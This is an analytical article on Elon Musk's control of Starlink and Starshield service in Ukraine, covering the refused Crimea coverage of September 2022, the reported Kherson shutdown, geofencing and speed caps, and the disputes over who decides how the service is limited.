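# Elon Musk, Starlink and the refusal to support Ukrainian strikes

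## How do Ukraine's forces use Starlink, and how can it be limited?

In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, to enable its Starlink internet service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, and Musk refused. The refusal raises the question of who decides which attacks a privately owned network can be used for, and whether a government that pays for the service can take that decision away from the owner. The answer depends partly on whether the owner is able to switch the service off.

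### The network and its arrival in Ukraine

Starlink is a commercial satellite internet service. The customer sets up a terminal, an antenna and receiver about the size of a folded newspaper, which sends data by radio to a satellite passing overhead. The satellite relays the data to a ground station connected to the internet, either directly or through other satellites. Replies come back the same way. Each satellite is in low orbit and crosses the sky in minutes, so the terminal has to keep switching between satellites, and continuous service requires a great many of them. SpaceX has launched Starlink satellites since 2019 and now runs more than 11,000, according to Reuters' *What is Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink?* (2026).

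Starlink's low orbit shortens the communication delay. Traditional communications satellites mostly orbit about 36,000 km up. A message and its reply must each travel up to the satellite and back down, which takes nearly half a second in total at the speed of light. With a satellite 500 km up, the same exchange takes about 7 milliseconds. Equipment on the ground adds to both delays, but the low-orbit delay stays short enough for a person to steer a moving vehicle by video.

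About an hour before the Russian invasion of 24 February 2022, a cyberattack hit Viasat, another satellite company that provided communications to Ukraine. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, appealed to Musk for Starlink. SpaceX activated the service, and the first terminals arrived on 28 February. They suited a country under bombardment: a terminal needs a view of the sky and some power, for which a car battery will do, but no working cable or mast nearby. It is also hard to jam, because it communicates along a narrow beam and a jammer has to get its own signal into that beam. (In August 2026 Russia announced a system meant to overload Starlink's receivers temporarily.)

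By 6 April 2022 SpaceX had sent Ukraine 5,000 terminals. It donated 3,667 of them and waived the monthly fees, while the US government's aid agency, USAID, bought the rest. By mid-August more than 20,000 were in service. Poland, the United States and other donors had by then paid all or part of the price of about 85 percent of the terminals, but only about 30 percent of the connection charges, which cost more over time. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026) gives an estimate of about 30,000 systems in Ukrainian use in February 2026. The number delivered is higher than the number working at any moment because terminals are lost at the front. In July 2022 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, asked Musk for 500 a month to replace losses.

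Ukraine's forces also use Starshield, SpaceX's more heavily encrypted service for government and military users. Starshield's communications service has its own encryption and dedicated terminals but, as Reuters explained, relies on the Starlink satellites as its backbone. Musk, however, describes the two as separate systems, with Starlink belonging to SpaceX and Starshield to the US government.

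### What the link does in combat

Much of the military use of Starlink is ordinary online communication. Units talk to their headquarters in encrypted group chats, and soldiers upload pictures of possible targets for commanders to choose from. A reconnaissance drone's crew streams its video online, and an artillery battery miles away uses it to see where its shells land and correct its aim. In all these uses, the Starlink terminal is on the ground or on the roof of a car, and the drone itself may be controlled over an ordinary radio link.

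Most of the trouble between Ukraine and SpaceX comes from mounting Starlink terminals on drones. Direct radio control works only as far as the horizon. For an antenna one metre above the water and a 50-metre mast on the shore, that limit is roughly 33 km, whereas Sevastopol is about 300 km from Odesa. A satellite link lets the operator control the drone regardless of the distance between them.

Ukraine's forces can use Starlink to steer a sea drone, an uncrewed boat packed with explosives, from the Ukrainian-held coast to a warship in harbour. A terminal fixed to the stern sends the boat's camera feed to an operator in a bunker, who sends steering commands back by the same route. The boat can hold a course by itself on the open sea, but near the harbour the operator needs the link to get past patrol boats and barriers, find the right ship, and correct the approach if the ship moves. In RUSI's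 *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), Sidharth Kaushal, a research fellow at a London defence think tank, says the antennas let operators guide the craft and use the video to classify targets.

If a drone boat loses its Starlink connection, the operator's video freezes and commands stop reaching the boat. Depending on its programming, it may drift, hold its last heading, or continue to a stored position that the target ship has since left. The operator can no longer recall it or tell a warship from a civilian ship. Cutting the connection therefore disrupts the attack but leaves an armed boat that nobody controls. Some of the boats in the September 2022 attempt reportedly washed ashore unexploded.

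Aircraft depend on the link in the same way, at several times the speed. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces currently use Starlink mostly for communications and data, and Starshield for flying drones. Some of these are strike drones, which hit depots, supply lines and command posts up to 125 miles (200 km) from the front. Others are interceptors, which pilots destroy incoming Russian attack drones by flying into them. Interception is air defence in the ordinary sense, and it needs Starshield's faster connection because the newer Russian drones have jet engines.

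### Ways of limiting service

The network needs a terminal's approximate location to aim a beam at it. SpaceX can therefore check each terminal's position against a map and calculate its speed from a series of positions.

A geofence is a software boundary outside which terminals get no service. It works on territory and cannot tell one side's terminals from the other's. SpaceX kept Russian-occupied areas, including Crimea, outside the boundary, which denied the service to Russian troops there and also to any Ukrainian unit or sea drone that crossed the line. On land the difficulty is that fronts move. In October 2022 advancing Ukrainian troops reported losing their connections in newly retaken areas, some of which Kyiv had not yet publicly declared liberated, and Ukraine had to ask for coverage as it went. (Reuters has since reported a deliberate cut during the Kherson counteroffensive the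 month before.)

A speed cap disconnects any terminal that moves faster than a set speed. There is nothing exotic about it. Starlink sells its aviation customers separate 300 mph and 450 mph plans, so speed is already a term of the product. In a war, the number chosen decides who loses service:

- At 100 mph (160 km/h), the level Ukrainian users reported on Starshield in October 2026, the cap excludes jet-powered and other fast drones, as The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) noted. Command posts, artillery spotters and sea drones stay connected.
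- At 60–70 km/h, which some operators also reported that month, a cap would reach a much wider group of reconnaissance and tactical drones, according to Marszałkowski (2026), in *Starlink limit hits Ukraine's drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX*. It would also catch a sea drone on its final sprint.

Neither setting distinguishes attack from defence. A speed filter can't tell an interceptor chasing a Russian drone towards a power station from a strike drone heading for a refinery, and the interceptor is less able to slow down because it has to catch its target. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* relayed Ukraine's report that drones stopped in mid-flight and fell out of the sky when service was throttled.

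SpaceX can also deactivate a single terminal, since each one has its own identification number and account. This is the most precise method, but it requires knowing who is using the terminal and why. Volunteers, foreign governments and private buyers all sent terminals to Ukraine, so for years the account holder's name did not reliably show who was using one. Some Ukrainian commanders assumed that SpaceX could not identify the terminals on strike drones, and would have to either tolerate them or switch everything off.

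### The approved list of February 2026

An approved list keeps every Starlink terminal in Ukraine off unless someone has registered it. Ukraine wanted this restriction because Russian troops had been using Starlink too.

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia. Reports in 2024 described terminals imported through third countries, registered to front men and used by Russian troops in occupied Ukraine for internet access and drone video (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). At the end of 2025, terminals began to appear on Russian drones able to strike 80 km behind the lines. An engineer with Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that nobody had seen the Molniya, a Russian attack drone, with Starlink before, "but now they're everywhere". On 27 January 2026, long-range Shahed drones, reportedly carrying terminals, hit a passenger train in Kharkiv region.

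Two restrictions followed within days. As of 1 February, Starlink automatically blocked terminals moving at speeds typical of drones, according to EMPR.media's *Fedorov Announces Starlink Terminal Verification in Ukraine and Fight Against Russian Drones*. Fedorov, by then defence minister, credited cooperation with Musk and SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell. On 2 February he announced that the cabinet had adopted a resolution creating the list of approved terminals, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026) reported. Under the procedure described in the Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones*, civilians take their terminals and identity papers to a public service centre, businesses apply through the government's online portal, and military communications officers enter terminal numbers in DELTA, the army's battlefield data system. The ministry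 decides which terminals to list, and SpaceX disconnects all others.

Fedorov soon declared that listed terminals were working and Russian ones were not. In UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*, his adviser Serhii Beskrestnov, a communications specialist known as "Flash", described a catastrophe in Russian command and a halt to assaults. Both men were describing their own side's success. The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, was more measured, but it also said the block was already degrading Russian drone attacks on Ukrainian supply routes, which Starlink had allowed to reach further. The institute dates the block to 1 February, before the list existed, so the first effects it saw probably came from the speed limit.

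To stop Russian drones, Ukraine accepted a limit on its own. The ministry announced that even approved terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly, which kept ordinary Starlink terminals off fast Ukrainian drones. Those drones then depended on Starshield, where a cap that Kyiv had not asked for appeared eight months later.

### SpaceX's rules on weapons

Starlink's contract terms give SpaceX grounds for using the other tools to limit service. The 2025 standard terms for US customers authorise service only at the location on the order or at others the company has approved. They prohibit mounting a terminal on any aircraft without prior written consent. SpaceX may suspend an account immediately and without notice for a breach, or at the request of a government agency, and it may enforce a rule even if it has not done so before. Agreements covering Ukraine's military terminals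 may differ from these consumer terms, but these are the published rules, and Musk cited Starlink's terms in October 2026.

At a conference in Washington on 8 February 2023, Shotwell publicly objected to the way Ukraine was using Starlink. SpaceNews reported that she was pleased to have helped Ukraine "in their fight for freedom" but said the service "was never intended to be weaponized". She accepted its use for military communications but not for controlling drones, which she called "not part of any agreement". She said the company had already acted: "There are things that we can do, and have done." Reuters also carried the remarks, in *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones* (Roulette, 2023). C4ISRNET (2023) noted that Shotwell did not detail how Ukraine had weaponized the service.

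Ukrainians reacted with "puzzlement and some ire", according to Fortune (2023). Defense One's *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military* (2023) contrasted SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell's explanation that Starlink was "never intended to be weaponized" with its part in recent US Army experiments aimed at firing on targets more quickly. This contrast weakens her explanation as a general principle, but does less to weaken the narrower claim that SpaceX had not agreed to this use by Ukraine.

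By October 2026 Musk was describing a different limit. He wrote that the commercial service is limited to "civilian or defensive use" and that offensive drone strikes are "explicitly a violation of the terms of use". In *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, Silverman (2026) compared his post with the wording still on the company's website, which says Starlink is "not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry".

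Musk's rule depends on the purpose of the use, while the published terms depend on whether Starlink is used in a weapon, so the two can give different answers. Musk's rule allows an interceptor drone protecting a city because the drone is defensive, but the terms explicitly exclude defensive weaponry. The terms allow chat messages coordinating an infantry assault, since no weapon carries the terminal, but Musk's rule doesn't, because the assault is offensive.

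In the published sentence, which is part of a clause about export controls, SpaceX says what it designed the product for and warns that modifying a terminal for military use may bring it under US arms-export law. This is also not quite a prohibition. The closest thing to an explicit ban is the rule on aircraft, which applies to civilian drones as well as armed ones.

Ukraine also disputed the facts. Beskrestnov, by then advising President Volodymyr Zelensky, replied that long-standing restrictions on the civilian system made such strikes impossible (Gatopoulos, 2026, *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms*). The low-speed rule of February 2026 supports his claim for terminals mounted on fast drones, provided SpaceX applied it to military terminals as the ministry had announced. The rule does not stop a stationary terminal in a dugout from relaying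 video for a strike.

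## What did Musk refuse in September 2022, and was his reason sound?

On the night of 16–17 September 2022, Ukraine's security service (the SBU) and navy sent a group of sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, steering them over Starlink. The boats lost their connection before reaching the harbour. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to provide coverage, he refused, and the attack failed. The published accounts agree on these events but differ on whether Starlink had ever worked in those waters and, if it had, when SpaceX stopped it.

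### The accounts and their corrections

The public first got a detailed account a year later, on 7 September 2023, when the Washington Post ran an excerpt from Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk*. Isaacson had shadowed Musk for two years and exchanged messages with him on the night of the attack. He wrote that Musk "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" within 100 km of the Crimean coast, and that the drones then "lost connectivity and washed ashore harmlessly". In this account, Musk broke up an attack that was already under way. Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military’s Access* reproduces the original passage, which also describes frantic calls from Ukrainians asking Musk to turn the service back on.

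Musk denied it within hours. "The Starlink regions in question were not activated. SpaceX did not deactivate anything," he wrote on X, in posts that Fortune (2023) reported. He said he had received an "emergency request" from government authorities to activate Starlink all the way to Sevastopol, and that the obvious aim was to sink most of the Russian fleet at anchor. If he had agreed, he wrote, SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation".

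Isaacson corrected his account in two posts. In the first, he wrote that Musk had declined to enable coverage in Crimea, which the Ukrainians had wrongly thought they already had. In the second, quoted in *Elon Musk’s biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct* (Hetzner, 2023), he admitted that he had mistakenly dated the policy to the night of the attack. He wrote that Musk now said it was already in force by then, without Ukraine's knowledge. Isaacson later told New York magazine that Musk had been "simply adhering to a policy he had previously implemented", according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. Musk was therefore the source for both Isaacson's original story and his retraction.

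The Washington Post also corrected its excerpt, but its wording didn't quite match Musk's. Its correction notice said Musk "had already disabled" coverage within 100 km of the coast before the attack began, while the new passage in the same article said he had decided not to enable it. In the book's revised text, as quoted by Greenspun (2023), Musk that night reaffirmed "a secret policy that he had implemented" to disable coverage there.

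Whether coverage was "never activated" or "disabled earlier" matters a good deal to Musk's defence, although the effect is the same for a boat that has just lost its signal. *At no point did I or anyone at SpaceX promise coverage* (Sharma, 2023) reported that Musk thanked Isaacson for the clarification and added that "the onus is meaningfully different" if he had refused a request rather than made a deliberate change to thwart Ukraine. But if he had removed working coverage some weeks before, to prevent this kind of attack and without telling Ukraine, then he had still made a deliberate change, only earlier.

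### What the Ukrainians say happened

Ukrainska Pravda's *Sea drones, Elon Musk, and high-precision missiles* (2024) quotes a person who was in the command bunker, who recalls that five boats were 70 km from the frigate Admiral Makarov, about an hour from striking it, when "we had our communications cut off". The team tried to bring the boats home and recovered two. Fedorov, who was also in the bunker, tried to change Musk's mind. Others appealed to American officials, who replied that SpaceX was a private firm and they could not pressure it.

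Ivan Lukashevych, the SBU general who led the mission, told Shuster (2026), in *Elon Musk Moves Against the Russians in Ukraine*, that the lead boat lost contact about 40 nautical miles (74 km) from the target. Suspecting a fault, he sent two more boats to the same spot, and they also lost contact "as soon as they crossed a certain line". He said that before the mission, two undercover officers had tested a terminal on a commercial ship from Constanța in Romania, past Crimea, to Poti in Georgia, and that "it worked perfectly" along that route.

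The pattern of failures supports Musk's account, since boats failing one after another at the same line looks more like a geofence than an engineer reacting to the attack. The test voyage is evidence against it, because a terminal could not have worked off Crimea if SpaceX had never activated the area. That evidence is weaker if the ship took a direct route between the two ports, which passes roughly 100 km south of Crimea's southern tip. Isaacson put the boundary at about that distance, so the officers may have been testing just outside it.

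The distances are also hard to reconcile. A boat 70 km from a ship in Sevastopol is at most about 70 km from the Crimean coast, so a boundary 100 km out should have stopped it earlier. The boundary may have been closer to the coast than Isaacson wrote, or the boats may have had service inside it for a while before losing it, but no published account establishes which.

Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said in September 2023 that Starlink "did not work for a certain period of time near Crimea" and that "there was simply no coverage there" (Pennington and Lyngaas, *Starlink in use on 'all front lines,' Ukraine spy chief says*). In a later interview relayed by Republic World (2023), he described a shutdown that lasted a month and did not begin at the moment of the attack. That quotation reached Republic World through Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, so it should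 be treated with caution. Still, an earlier shutdown would explain more of the testimony than either Isaacson's first version or the claim that coverage was "never activated". In that case, the Ukrainians had previously found coverage, and nobody had told them that a boundary had since appeared.

The six "drone submarines" in Isaacson's account were almost certainly surface boats. Ukrainska Pravda and Lukashevych both describe them that way, each carrying a little over 100 kg of explosive.

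### Escalation, sanctions and the president

Musk's reason at the time was fear of nuclear war. "This could be a giant disaster," he texted Isaacson that evening, and he spoke of "a non-trivial possibility" that the attack would lead to a nuclear exchange with Starlink partly responsible. The Russian ambassador to the United States had warned him. In the original excerpt, which Kennedy quotes at length in *Isaacson’s screw-up over Crimea will hurt his book*, Musk had just spoken to the ambassador, who told him explicitly that an attack on Crimea would bring a nuclear response. In the revised book, they spoke a few weeks earlier and the ambassador said that such an attack *could* bring one. The earlier date fits a policy that Musk had already adopted by September. Musk also called the ambassador to assure him that Starlink was for defensive purposes only.

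Musk gave a different explanation in September 2023, days after the excerpt appeared, at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. According to the transcript in Grabien's *Elon Musk*, he said the region around Crimea "was actually turned off", originally because US sanctions covered Crimea and SpaceX could not turn on service there "without explicit government approval". He said the Ukrainians had given no warning and had called in the middle of the night. He also said he would have switched the service on if he had received "a presidential directive" (The Daily Beast, *Elon Musk on Starlink Scandal*), but that the Ukrainian government "is not in charge of U.S. people or companies".

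The sanctions claim has a legal basis. An executive order of December 2014 bans the direct or indirect export of services from the United States to Crimea. The *Ukraine-/Russia-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2022), issued by OFAC, the Treasury office that runs US sanctions, put that ban into effect. OFAC's *General License No. 8* permits the sending and receiving of messages involving Crimea, but it excludes the sale or provision of equipment and of capacity on transmission facilities, "such as satellite or terrestrial network activity", which is what Starlink sells. The licence makes no exception for Ukraine's armed forces, though Treasury might not have enforced the ban against a service to them. Snopes (2023) asked the department whether sanctions prohibited activation and had received no reply when it published.

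So a company lawyer could in good faith have advised against turning Starlink on near Crimea, and Musk's two reasons can both be true. Sanctions may explain why the area was off to begin with, and fear of escalation why he would not change it that night, as his word "originally" suggests. But sanctions don't explain the refusal well. Musk did not mention them to Isaacson during the attack, or in his posts of 7 September 2023. *Elon Musk insists he's restricting Ukraine's access to Starlink* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that when he defended limits on Ukraine's use of Starlink in February 2023, he cited the danger of a third world war. It would also be odd to describe compliance with a published sanctions order as a secret policy.

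The remark about the president raises a further difficulty. A firm that wants to provide a service but is blocked by sanctions needs permission, and can apply for it. Musk instead said he would have acted on an order, which makes sense only if he was unwilling to help on his own account but accepted that an elected government could take the risk for him. That is a respectable view, but it meant that nothing would happen unless Washington moved first, and the Americans whom the Ukrainians reached that night said they had no power over a private company. The refusal stood because each side treated the decision as the other's to make.

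### Testing the forecast

Six weeks later, Ukraine carried out an attack similar to the one Musk had prevented. On 29 October 2022 it attacked Sevastopol with seven sea drones and nine aerial drones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ex-Navy captain*. Participants told Ukrainska Pravda that one boat struck the Admiral Makarov, by then the fleet's flagship, and knocked out half its engines, while others got into the bays and hit a minesweeper and an oil terminal. Russia responded by suspending its part in a deal on Ukrainian grain exports, but it rejoined within days and did not use a nuclear weapon.

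It did not do so afterwards either. Sea drones damaged the bridge between Crimea and Russia in July 2023, and missiles wrecked the Black Sea Fleet's headquarters in Sevastopol that September. According to Euromaidan Press' *Five Russian ships hit Ukrainian naval drone-laid mines in 2023* (2025), Ukrainian strikes had destroyed up to a third of the fleet by the end of 2024 and driven the remaining ships out of Crimea to Russian ports. In August 2026 the commander of Ukraine's drone forces told AP (2026) that recent strikes were the first phase of a campaign to make Crimea useless to Russian forces.

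There was contrary evidence before the request. Ukraine had sunk the Black Sea Fleet's previous flagship, the Moskva, in April 2022. On 31 July, Russia's Navy Day, a drone hit the fleet's headquarters in Sevastopol (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Drone attacks Russia’s Black Sea Fleet HQ in Crimea’s Sevastopol*, 2022). That was seven weeks before Musk refused, so if any attack on Crimea crossed a red line, Ukraine had already crossed it.

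All this counts strongly against the ambassador's warning, especially in its original form, that an attack *would* bring a nuclear response. It counts less against Musk's claim that an attack could do so. Suppose each attack of this kind carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear escalation. One attack without escalation, like the one in October, would then be very weak evidence against that risk. A longer series would be stronger evidence. If the risks were independent, the chance of twenty attacks passing without escalation would be about 36 percent, compared with about 1 percent if each carried a 20 percent risk. The record since 2022 is therefore strong evidence against a high risk but only weak evidence against a small one, and even a small risk of nuclear war is worth worrying about.

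Each attack that Russia absorbed made the next less shocking, so the strikes of 2024 or 2026 are weak evidence of how Russia would have reacted in September 2022, when it was losing ground fast and its leaders were making nuclear threats. A former White House staffer later told Reuters that some senior US officials shared Musk's worry that autumn. The October attack is better evidence because it came during the same tense period.

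Musk could also argue that the October attack was smaller than the one he had feared, but the boats of September 2022 could not have carried out that larger attack. He had imagined a "mini Pearl Harbor", with most of the fleet sunk at anchor in one night, whereas Ukraine took two years to wear the fleet down. There were five or six boats in September, and Lukashevych, speaking to Ukrainska Pravda under his call sign, Hunter, said his team knew that a drone "couldn't sink a large ship" and hoped to put one out of action for a long time. After October the SBU enlarged the warhead in stages from 108 kg to 850 kg because it had concluded that the early boats were too weak.

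Musk can hardly be blamed for not knowing this, because Ukraine had told him the opposite. When Fedorov texted him to plead for coverage, he boasted that the boats "can destroy any cruiser or submarine", which supported Musk's fear of a catastrophe.

The legal part of his reasoning is weaker. Musk told Isaacson he believed Russian law and doctrine required a nuclear response to an attack on Crimea. If he meant that Russian law treats Crimea as Russian soil, the same soon applied to Kherson region, which Moscow declared annexed on 30 September 2022. Ukrainian troops retook the city of Kherson that November, and Russia retreated across the Dnipro without using nuclear weapons.

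On this evidence, Musk's fear was reasonable in September 2022, but he was too confident about what would provoke Russia. Isaacson wrote that Musk had thought, "probably correctly", that enabling the September attack would cause a major war. That verdict is harder to defend, because Isaacson published it in September 2023, almost a year after the October attack.

### The ships that stayed afloat

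Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelensky, wrote that by sparing the ships Musk had "allowed this fleet to fire Kalibr missiles at Ukrainian cities", and that "civilians, children are being killed" as a result. He attributed the refusal to "a cocktail of ignorance and big ego". The Kalibr is a cruise missile that the Admiral Makarov can launch.

Musk answered Podolyak by calling for a truce, as DW's *Ukraine* (2023) reported, which addressed the war but not the ships. Isaacson defended the refusal more directly, writing that Musk thought, "probably correctly", that the strike would cause a major war. Such a war would have been worse than whatever the fleet did next, so this defence depends on whether the forecast was right.

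Podolyak's charge has merit, but it assumes that the attack would have worked. Lukashevych admitted that some of the early boats sank or blew up on the way. Any that arrived might have disabled one or two ships, and Russia had other ships, submarines and aircraft from which to fire missiles. But the Makarov stayed undamaged for six more weeks, during which Russia began its mass missile attacks on Ukrainian cities and power plants, on 10 October. The refusal probably left Russia with somewhat more firepower when those attacks began, though nobody can trace a particular death to it.

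### The Kherson shutdown

In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had gone further in September 2022 by ordering a Starlink shutdown on land, while Ukraine was pushing to retake Kherson region, north of Crimea. Three people familiar with the command said he told Michael Nicolls, a senior engineer, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. "We have to do this," Nicolls told colleagues, according to one of them. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals and saw the hexagonal coverage cells go dark on the company's internal map. Parts of Donetsk province also lost service. The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) reprints the investigation, for which Reuters interviewed more than three dozen people.

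At the front, soldiers panicked, reconnaissance drones lost contact, and artillery units that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav because of the shutdown. Ukraine later took the town, so the shutdown only delayed the advance there.

Reuters could not establish what prompted the order, exactly when Musk gave it or how long the outage lasted. One source dated the outage to 30 September and the other two to around then. All three inferred that Musk gave the order because he feared Russian nuclear retaliation. SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without naming an error, and neither Musk nor Nicolls responded.

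The order was probably given, though the reason for it is less certain. The three people described the order and its execution from inside the company, and Ukrainians separately described the effects. A one-word denial is weak evidence against these accounts. Still, anonymous sources can be wrong, and troops could have lost service without any order if they advanced beyond the geofence.

If SpaceX did cut coverage around Beryslav, that was a graver act than the refusal over Sevastopol. A commander who is refused coverage in a new area can postpone the attack or find another radio. The units around Beryslav had planned on a service they already had, and they lost it in the middle of a battle without warning or explanation, not knowing whether to blame a fault, Russian sabotage or SpaceX. The boat crews off Crimea also mistakenly believed they had coverage, but on Musk's account SpaceX didn't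 change its settings there. Changing them at Kherson would put the responsibility on Musk, by the test of onus he proposed in 2023.

The Reuters report does not refute Musk's statement that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything", because he was referring to "the regions in question", meaning the waters off Crimea, and not to Kherson. It does contradict what he wrote in March 2025, when rumours of a cut-off were circulating. He posted, "We would never do such a thing." Zadorozhnyy recalled in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* that Musk also wrote that "Starlink will never turn off its terminals", however much he disagreed with policy on Ukraine.

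It also weakens the sanctions explanation Musk gave at the All-In Summit. The February 2022 sanctions order covered the Russian-backed "republics" in Donetsk and Luhansk, and an OFAC licence excludes satellite capacity there, as the earlier one does for Crimea. The order does not name Kherson. Sanctions might account for some of the cells without service in Donetsk, but of the reasons Musk has given for Crimea, only the fear of escalation would also explain an order to cut off Ukrainian troops at Beryslav, in Kherson.

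## Did Pentagon contracts take the decision away from Musk?

On the night of the Sevastopol attack, American officials told the Ukrainians that SpaceX was a private firm they could not pressure. It seemed that a government that bought the service could set the terms, so Musk would no longer have to choose which attacks to support. The Pentagon began buying Starlink for Ukraine in 2023, but in October 2026 Ukraine's fast drones still lost their connections, and Musk and the US government each said the decision belonged to the other.

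### From gift to contract

SpaceX first asked the Pentagon for money in September 2022, the same month that Musk refused the Sevastopol request. Its director of government sales wrote that the company could not keep donating terminals, or paying for their service, indefinitely. CNN published the contents of the letter on 13 October. SpaceX put the cost of Ukraine's government and military use at more than $120 million for the rest of that year and close to $400 million for the next twelve months. On 15 October, after an outcry, Musk wrote "The hell with it" and promised to keep funding Ukraine for free. SpaceX withdrew the request. Shotwell later told Isaacson that the Pentagon had had a $145 million cheque ready for her.

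The reversal was generous, but it also postponed the contract that might have settled who was in charge. On 1 June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine but withheld the terms, citing operational security.

The argument continued after the purchase. When Isaacson's excerpt appeared that September, Jack Reed, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said no private citizen could "have the last word" on national security (Fortune, 2023). Other Democrats on the committee asked the Pentagon why Musk, rather than an official, had been deciding when Ukraine could use the network.

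Isaacson wrote that SpaceX had sold or licensed Starshield satellites and services to the US military and other agencies, and that this let the government decide how they were used in Ukraine. In interviews he added that Musk had sold the military full control of a certain amount of Starlink equipment, and so no longer set its geofence or its terms of use. If so, Musk could not repeat his 2022 refusal with that equipment. But Isaacson published no agreement, and he had just had to correct his account of Starlink's coverage near Crimea.

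Starshield grew quickly. The Space Force signed its first contract for the service in September 2023, for up to $70 million over a year. Defense Daily's *SpaceX’s Starshield Has Received Most Task Orders in $660 Million* reports that demand for low-orbit communications exceeded the Space Force's expectations, and that most of the $660 million in orders went to Starshield. Ukraine's forces gained access in 2024. In December of that year, Bloomberg reported that a new contract would connect 2,500 more terminals in Ukraine to the service, which 500 were already using.

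### Who pays, who may direct, who holds the switch

A government can pay for a service without gaining any right to direct it. For example, early in the war USAID delivered thousands of terminals under a draft agreement that prohibited "military use", but it did not monitor whether Ukraine complied, according to the inspector general's report described in Bloomberg's *USAID Faulted for Oversight Gaps on Ukraine’s Starlink Terminals* (2025). The agency therefore did not reliably know how the terminals it supplied were being used.

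The right to direct the service depends on the contract, about which little evidence has been published. The fullest description comes from a critic, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. Himes (2026) wrote to Musk that Starshield in Ukraine is a service the US government buys, and that its reliance on Starlink satellites "in no way" authorises SpaceX to change it alone. He distinguished this service from the government-owned systems that SpaceX is developing.

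Musk's description of Starshield as government property may fit satellites that the Pentagon has bought outright, but if Himes is right, it doesn't fit the satellites carrying Ukraine's traffic, because SpaceX owns those.

Himes did not quote a clause, though, and neither SpaceX nor the Pentagon has published one. The standard clause in US government contracts for commercial services allows changes to the terms only if both parties agree in writing. If the Starshield contract contains that clause, SpaceX could not add a speed cap alone, and strictly speaking neither could the Pentagon. But if the contract already includes a speed limit, or incorporates SpaceX's own rules on use, SpaceX could enforce either without changing the terms. The answer depends on what the secret wording says about who may order a restriction, how much notice the customer gets, and whether the company may suspend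 service for a breach.

SpaceX has the technical ability to change the service, whoever owns the satellites. In 2025 the Space Force gave the first details of MILNET, a planned constellation of 480 government-owned communications satellites. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that SpaceX employees would operate it, supervised by Space Force personnel. In such a system, an officer might give the orders, but the contractor's engineers would carry them out.

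A contract can make an unauthorised change unlawful without making it impossible. The Pentagon could demand a correction or withhold payment, but either would take days or weeks, and a drone whose link fails in flight is usually lost within minutes.

### Fourteen October

The test came during a dispute over Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries. Trump blamed the attacks for high energy prices before the November midterm elections and wanted them to stop. Experts mostly blamed the US-Israeli war with Iran, which had largely shut the Strait of Hormuz. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, Trump's envoys Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated with the continuing strikes.

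Overnight on 13–14 October, Starshield terminals on fast-moving Ukrainian drones began to lose their connections. Beskrestnov said Ukraine's forces had received no warning, The Insider reported. By that evening Fedorov, who had already left the defence ministry, had announced that service at up to 160 km/h was coming back and asked Musk to remove the limit entirely.

The connection was unreliable even below the limit. A Ukrainian airborne corps reported losing it for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110–120 km/h, and one drone unit cancelled some missions, according to h.ua's *SpaceX обмежила швидкість Starlink для ЗСУ* (2026). During a dropout of that length, a drone flies 300 to 670 metres with nobody steering it. Wind may partly explain why connections dropped below the limit. If the cap applies to ground speed, a strong tailwind could push a drone past it while the pilot's airspeed reading stayed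 well below.

The cap gives Russian air defences more time to shoot down a drone and mobile targets more time to leave. A drone flying at 320 km/h reaches a depot 200 km away in about 38 minutes, but at 160 km/h it needs 75 minutes. Cook reported that pilots described roughly this change, with some of Ukraine's most-used drones able to fly at only half their previous speed.

Interceptors fare worse because Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly at 300 to 400 km/h, and the newer Geran-5 can reach 600 km/h. An interceptor held to 160 km/h falls about 3 km behind a 350 km/h drone every minute, so its pilot can't chase the drone and has to have the interceptor waiting in its path. With five minutes' warning, the slow interceptor can reach any point within about 13 km of its launch site. At 320 km/h, it could reach 27 km and cover four times the area. Ukraine would need about four times as many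 crews to protect the same ground with the slow interceptors, and each crew would get one pass at the target.

A crew could let a drone fly faster without a link. That might work for part of a strike on a fixed target, but it is no use against a target moving at 350 km/h.

### Who gave the order?

Musk answered Fedorov within hours. He wrote that Starshield systems are "owned and controlled by the U.S. government", and that the US military and "ultimately POTUS" (the president) decide any limits on them, according to Meduza's *‘Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the U.S. government.’* (2026). The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield for Ukraine, sources say* (2026).

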